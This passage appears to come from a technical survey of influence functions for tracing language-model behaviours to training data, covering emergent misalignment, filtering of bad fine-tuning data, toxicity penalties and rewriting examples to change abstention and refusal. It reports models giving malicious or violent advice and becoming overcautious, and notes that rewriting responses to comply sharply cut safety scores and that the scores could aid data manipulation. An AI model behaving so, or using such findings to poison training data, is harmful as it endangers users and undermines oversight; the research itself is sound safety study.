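$$\text{score}(z)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla\ell_q(\theta^{\text{ft}})^{\top}(G_{\text{ft}}+\lambda_{\text{ft}}I)^{-1}(G_{\text{pt}}+\lambda_{\text{pt}}I)^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

Bao and colleagues drop the factor $\alpha/N$, which is the same for every text. They also absorb the penalty into the fine-tuning damping $\lambda_{\text{ft}}$.

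A simpler approach would score the pretraining texts on the fine-tuned model, as if it had been trained in one stage. This fails if fine-tuning replaced the final layer, for example with one that sorts texts into two classes, because the model no longer produces the next-token probabilities needed to compute the pretraining loss.

Bao and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values by comparing two fine-tuned models, BLOOMZ-560m and dolly-v2-3b, with their pretrained versions. The distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained parameters was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained parameter vector. This makes the assumption plausible, but the models' developers never trained with the penalty, so the fine-tuned parameters need not be the minimum that the derivation assumes.

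The multi-stage scores did well in the fact-finding test described earlier. But a sentence that states a fact may have little effect on the model's answer, and Bao and colleagues did not retrain the model without the selected texts.

In an example from Bao and colleagues, dolly-v2-3b wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score stated that the cookies are not a tradition in China and that a very similar cookie existed in nineteenth-century Kyoto. The article may still have strengthened the model's association between fortune cookies and China. But Bao and colleagues had selected the candidate articles for their similarity in meaning to the query, so an article about fortune cookies would probably have ranked first even if the scores were inaccurate.

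### A removal test on fine-tuning data

The researchers who compared factual and reasoning questions in Cohere's models also used retraining to test whether EK-FAC scores, which are based on log-probability, predict changes in accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or subtraction, and separately on 10,000 examples from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. They then removed the examples with the most positive influence on 50 validation questions and fine-tuned the original model again, five times for each setting. The table shows average accuracy on the same 50 questions.

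| Test | Examples removed | Random removal | Gradient similarity | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| DROP | 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| DROP | 1,500 | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| DROP | 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| RACE | 1,000 | 85% | 84% | 80% |
| RACE | 1,500 | 83% | 78% | 76% |
| RACE | 2,000 | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| RACE | 2,500 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy more than random removal in every case, by up to 19 points. The advantage over gradient similarity was smaller, and it disappeared when 1,000 examples were removed from DROP. Each question counts for 2 points of accuracy, and results varied by several points between runs, so the small differences mean little.

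In a similar test on GPT-2 small, the researchers removed 300 documents and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so higher is worse). Perplexity was 22.15 when the documents were chosen at random, 22.45 when they were chosen by gradient similarity, and 23.05 when they were chosen by EK-FAC.

This is good evidence that EK-FAC can find fine-tuning examples that affect accuracy on particular questions, and it helps balance the failures that Li and colleagues found with other approximations. It supports the same researchers' conclusions about reasoning only indirectly, because those conclusions are based on pretraining documents that nobody removed.

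### Scoring a trait instead of a reply

DROP answers are short, so a researcher who wants to explain one can use the answer itself as the query. An unwanted trait is harder to express as a query. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, training a model on data that is bad in one narrow way makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice. The influence scores for one malicious reply may mostly reflect its wording and layout, as with the harmful replies in the tests by Li and colleagues.

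Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore changed the quantity whose gradient enters the formula. Instead of the log-probability of a reply, they used the strength of the trait inside the network. They began with a vector $\mathbf{v}$, a direction in the activations of one layer that represents a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). If $a(x;\theta)$ is the layer's activation on a test text $x$, the strength of the trait is

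$$f_{\mathbf{v}}(\theta)=\mathbf{v}^{\top}a(x;\theta)$$

and the score of a training example becomes

$$\text{score}(z)=-\frac1N\,\nabla f_{\mathbf{v}}(\theta)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

A positive score predicts that training on one more copy of the example would increase the activation along $\mathbf{v}$. The curvature correction and the training example's gradient are the same as before.

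In one query, Kowal and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model how to get revenge. It gave a violent reply that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They summarised the influential training examples by grouping them with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. Under the standard scores, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. Under concept influence, they concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and came almost entirely from the bad half of the training data.

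The top group for concept influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group for the standard method, but the two scores aren't comparable because one measures a change in activation and the other a change in log-probability. A single reply is also little evidence of what each method finds, and retraining provides better evidence.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the examples, trained new models on filtered data and had another language model rate the replies for each trait from 0 to 100. Concept influence changed the ratings more predictably than standard influence across the datasets and traits, although they call the two methods comparable in the paper's abstract. In several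 cases, training on only the top 10–20% of examples produced a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 to about 10.

### Cheaper probes

If the trait already corresponds to a direction in the activations, it may be unnecessary to calculate gradients at all. Kowal and colleagues show that simpler methods follow from concept influence if one drops the curvature correction and ignores how the parameters connect the activations of different texts. What remains is the push that a training example exerts on the activations along $\mathbf{v}$. A method called projection difference approximates this push by comparing the training response $y$ with the response $y'$ that the model would have given to the same prompt:

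$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

An even simpler method, the vector filter, uses only $\mathbf{v}^{\top}a(x,y)$. It measures how strongly the training response shows the trait, whether or not the model would already have responded that way.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with concept influence, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. The simple methods worked well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as dangerous medical advice does. They were much less reliable for mathematical mistakes, and the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. Wrong sums don't resemble evil text, so methods that rely on that resemblance can miss them, even if training on them makes the model worse.

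The vector filter, which takes the least computation, did best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but the "evil" rating rose only to 0.8. These ratings are all close to zero on a scale of 100, so the more notable result may be that the other 95% of the conversations were unnecessary for reaching the same instruction score.

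### Bad examples with unequal effects

A classifier can usually separate bad advice from good. Influence scores would add something if they could also show which bad advice does the most damage. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no good advice mixed in.

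They built the query from ten replies to each of 44 test questions. If a judge rates reply $k$ as having misalignment $s_k$, and the average for that question is $\bar s$, the query gradient is

$$\sum_k (s_k-\bar s)\,\nabla\log p(y_k\mid x)$$

added up over the questions. Replies that are worse than average count positively and the others negatively. As in the studies of grammar, this largely cancels whatever the replies have in common, such as being in English or giving advice.

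For each condition, Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models with different starting values and data orders. Models trained on the full dataset gave misaligned replies about 45% of the time, and removing a random 20% of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

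The scores also predicted misalignment in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time, misalignment mostly rose with influence, from about 20 points below that of a model trained on a random tenth to about 20 points above it. Some of this range may reflect how well the models learned to give bad career advice. Training on the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%.

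A random 5% of the examples was enough to produce at least as much misalignment as the full dataset, which helps explain the small drop from 45% to 40%. After the most influential fifth is deleted, thousands of examples remain that can teach the same thing, so deletion has little effect even though the deleted examples are effective on their own.

The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores from one model helped to filter the data for another, but not as well as that model's own scores. So an example's influence depends partly on what the model had already learned, not only on the example's text.

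Rosser and Lee got a less favourable result for EK-FAC in a July 2026 post, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed half of the mixture by various methods and retrained.

| Method used to choose 6,000 examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
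| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the method based on shifts in activations, but reduced misalignment much less. When bad examples are easy to recognise, having a language model read them is clearly better than calculating their influence. The results of Paulo and colleagues suggest that influence is more useful when every example is bad and the aim is to find which ones matter most.

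### Behaviours that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee used this mixture only to check their methods. In their main experiment, they studied seven habits of a chat assistant, including bold formatting, giving both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests. They took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as it was after midtraining and fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. They then removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest for a habit.

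For every habit except refusal, removing the top-ranked examples was generally no better than removing random ones. Under 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model validate feelings any less.

Training on coding problems alone produced most of the habits, though bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker and refusal did not increase. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned an assistant character during midtraining, which included conversations and worked reasoning, and that almost any fine-tuning brings this character out. If so, no small group of fine-tuning examples is responsible for these habits. Filtering was somewhat more effective when they started from the model before midtraining, which fits this explanation.

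Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced refusal, and adding them to the coding data brought it back, as one would expect if the model had learned refusal from particular examples.

The result for bold formatting is less certain. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from training documents, but the model still used bold in just as many answers. A reader of their post reported a quick replication in which removing the markers did reduce the use of bold, as long as they were not removed only from the coding data.

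### Deleting, penalising and rewriting

If deleting text with high influence scores has little effect, either the scores are wrong or deletion is too weak a change. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found some of both problems when they tried to make language models less toxic. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the documents by their influence on toxic replies and retrained without the highest-ranked ones. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but raised perplexity by 21%.

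Many of the top documents ranked highly because of ordinary words and punctuation. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each document's influence on harmless replies, and scored individual tokens so that one toxic sentence would not condemn a whole document. They selected at most 2% of the tokens, including the neighbours of high-scoring ones. They kept these tokens in the text but trained the model to make them less probable, with the loss

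$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

where $T$ is the set of selected tokens and $\lambda=1$. In both pretraining and fine-tuning, this made models up to ten times less toxic than untreated ones. The scores could also come from a smaller model. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on an H100 GPU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and some shortcuts in the calculation.

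The penalty is a much stronger intervention than deletion. Deleting a toxic sentence stops the model from learning from it, but the model can still learn toxicity from similar sentences. The penalty uses the same sentence to teach the model to avoid such language.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* makes the comparison more directly by applying several interventions to the same examples. The main behaviour studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples. They used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 examples with the most positive influence on abstention and the 1,600 with the most negative. They deleted each group, doubled its weight or replaced its responses. When replacing responses, they kept the questions the same and wrote new responses that either declined to answer or agreed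 to comply.

Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had unstable effects on abstention. These changes worked no better than the same changes to random examples, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Changing the size of the weight did not help. Rewriting the responses had a much larger effect. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the researchers rewrote 1,600 responses as abstentions.

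| Model | No change | Random examples | Most positive influence | Most negative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Some of the gain came from excessive caution. In OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68–71% after the researchers rewrote the influential examples. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

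They repeated the experiment for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The next table gives the model's safety score on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests. Without any intervention, the score was 84.1%.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Random | Most positive influence | Most negative influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 80.6% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Weight doubled | 85.3% | 81.6% | 86.3% |
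| Rewritten to refuse | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.8% |
| Rewritten to comply | 63.1% | 41.6% | 58.4% |

The influence scores predict that doubling the weight of the most positive examples will make the model safer and that doubling the weight of the most negative will make it less safe, but the opposite happened in both cases. Deleting random examples changed the safety score by 3.5 points, more than deleting either influential group did, so the effects of reweighting may be no larger than chance variation. Rewriting responses so that they complied had a clear effect, but it did not always matter which examples were rewritten. On WildJailbreak, another set of harmful requests, rewriting the most positive examples lowered the safety score from 79% to 33%, and rewriting random ones lowered it to 35%.

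### Reading a score as a cause

The success of rewriting does not rescue the original prediction. An influence score concerns the example as it stands, whereas replacing the response turns example $z$ into a new example $z'$. To a first approximation, the effect on the query is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{score}(z')-\text{score}(z)=\frac1N\,\nabla\ell_q^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[\nabla\mathcal{L}(z',\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)\big]$$

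This can be large even if the original example had no influence, because the new response contains a strong signal of its own. The formula also requires both scores to come from the same checkpoint. Retraining changes the gradients and curvature, so comparing a score from the old model with one from the new model would not isolate the effect of the new response.

The scores do seem to identify relevant questions. One highly ranked example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response was a refusal. An example with strongly negative influence was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response was a confident comparison. Teaching the model to decline such a question is a good way to increase abstention, whether or not the original response had reduced it.

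In tests on OLMo 2 1B, ranking examples by the absolute size of their influence worked about as well as keeping the sign when choosing which responses to rewrite. The sign indicates whether an example strengthens or weakens a behaviour, so the scores were evidently more useful for finding related examples than for predicting their effects. Knowing where a model is easiest to change could also help someone manipulate its training data.

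Selected examples may have contributed to a behaviour even if deleting them does not remove it, since Paulo and colleagues found that a small share of the bad advice could replace the rest. To tell whether the examples are redundant causes or irrelevant, researchers can also train on them alone, or add them to data that do not produce the behaviour, as Rosser and Lee did with refusal.
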